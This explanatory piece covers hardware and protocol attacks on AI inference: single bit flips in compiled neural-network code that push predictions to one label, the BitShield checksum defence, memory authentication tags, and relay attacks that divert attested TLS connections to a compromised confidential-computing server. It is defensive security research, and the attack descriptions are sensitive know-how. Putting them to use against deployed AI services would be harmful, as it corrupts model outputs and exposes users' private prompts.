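Attackers can target a network's code as well as its weights, because developers often compile the network into a stand-alone program whose code also sits in memory. Chen, Yuan and colleagues, in *BITSHIELD* (2025), compiled 13 networks and flipped every bit of their code, one at a time. For an average of 2.88% of the bits, a single flip reduced the network to random guessing. Attacks on weights have often needed more than 20 flips to do as much damage, partly because they targeted weights stored as small integers. Storing the weights that way doesn't protect the code.

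In one example, a bit flip changes a copy instruction into one that ends the current function early. If this happens in the network's last layer, the output may stay all zeros, and the network gives the same answer every time. About 80% of the harmful bits had a similar effect, pushing most predictions towards a single label. A medical scanner with such a flip might label every patient healthy.

A program could compare a checksum of its weights or code with the correct value, but the comparison is also code, and a bit flip in the right place skips it. BitShield makes this harder by checking whether the network is reaching its decisions in a normal way. It scrambles some of the numbers used in this check so that only the correct checksum of the code can unscramble them. If an attacker flips a bit in the code, the checksum changes, the numbers come out wrong and BitShield raises an alarm. BitShield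 stopped 97.51% of attacks in tests and slowed the networks by 2.47% on average. An attacker who can keep trying would therefore succeed about once in 40 attempts, although the failed attempts would probably raise alarms.

Authentication tags would have caught all of these flips, in weights and in code, as long as they covered that memory. The attacker can't produce a matching tag without the key, and flipping a bit in the tag itself also makes the check fail. The check is built into the chip's circuits, so there is no instruction in memory to skip. It doesn't need version numbers, because a flip creates new data instead of restoring old data. The attacker could still stop the scanner, because the chip halts when a check fails.

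Encryption without tags would not help and might make things worse. With AES-XTS, one flipped bit scrambles a whole 16-byte block, which holds eight 16-bit weights. Each scrambled weight has an even chance of having a 1 as its top exponent bit, which would make it large, so the chance that all eight stay small is 1 in 256. The attacker could no longer control how the weights change, but would almost certainly do some damage.

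Whether Rowhammer breaks a security guarantee depends on what the chip's maker promised. GuardNN (with integrity protection on), MgX and TNPU are designed to detect changes to external memory, and would detect these flips. An ordinary GPU comes with no such guarantee. The H100's confidential mode is a harder case, because it keeps weights in HBM without tags on the grounds that nobody can reach memory inside the package. Software that flipped a bit there would change data inside the trusted chip without anyone opening the package. The trusted-chip assumption rules this out, but NVIDIA's argument for that assumption addresses only people who open packages.

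### A secure connection to the wrong machine

Even if every chip works correctly, the user's data can go to the wrong one. Services that use attestation usually combine it with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. In attested TLS, the server proves during the connection that it runs approved software in a genuine TEE. The user's device then sends the prompt over that connection.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection relying on remote attestation to a compromised machine without the user noticing. The protocol checks which software is running but doesn't establish which server is running it. Suppose a chat service has 1,000 servers with the same software, and an attacker has extracted the secrets of one. All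 1,000 pass the same check, so an attacker who also controls part of the network can send a chosen user to the compromised server. This gets around the kind of protection that Apple wanted from target diffusion.

In a relay attack, the compromised machine doesn't need a good report of its own. It passes the user's challenge to an honest server and sends back that server's report, so the user checks one machine and encrypts the data for another. TEE.fail similarly borrowed a report from a GPU in a different computer. The report can be tied to the connection cryptographically, for example by including the connection's key. The Dresden team tested seven ways of doing this, and none prevented relay attacks.

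The affected systems include Private Processing, which Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp, and Contrast, a product from the German company Edgeless Systems. The flaw has a CVE number and a high severity rating, so its discoverers and the vendors can't dismiss it as outside the threat model. However, it breaks a guarantee of the protocol rather than the chip. The processor correctly signed a statement about its own software, and no processor maker promised that the user's data would go to that same processor.

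The IETF's SEAT working group is developing a standard for attested connections and using formal verification to prove mathematically that the protocol has the properties its designers want. In the meantime, a list of known machines, like the one in Sakurai's TEE Anchor, would catch an unlisted machine that presents its own report. It wouldn't by itself catch a relay, because the relayed report comes from a machine on the list.
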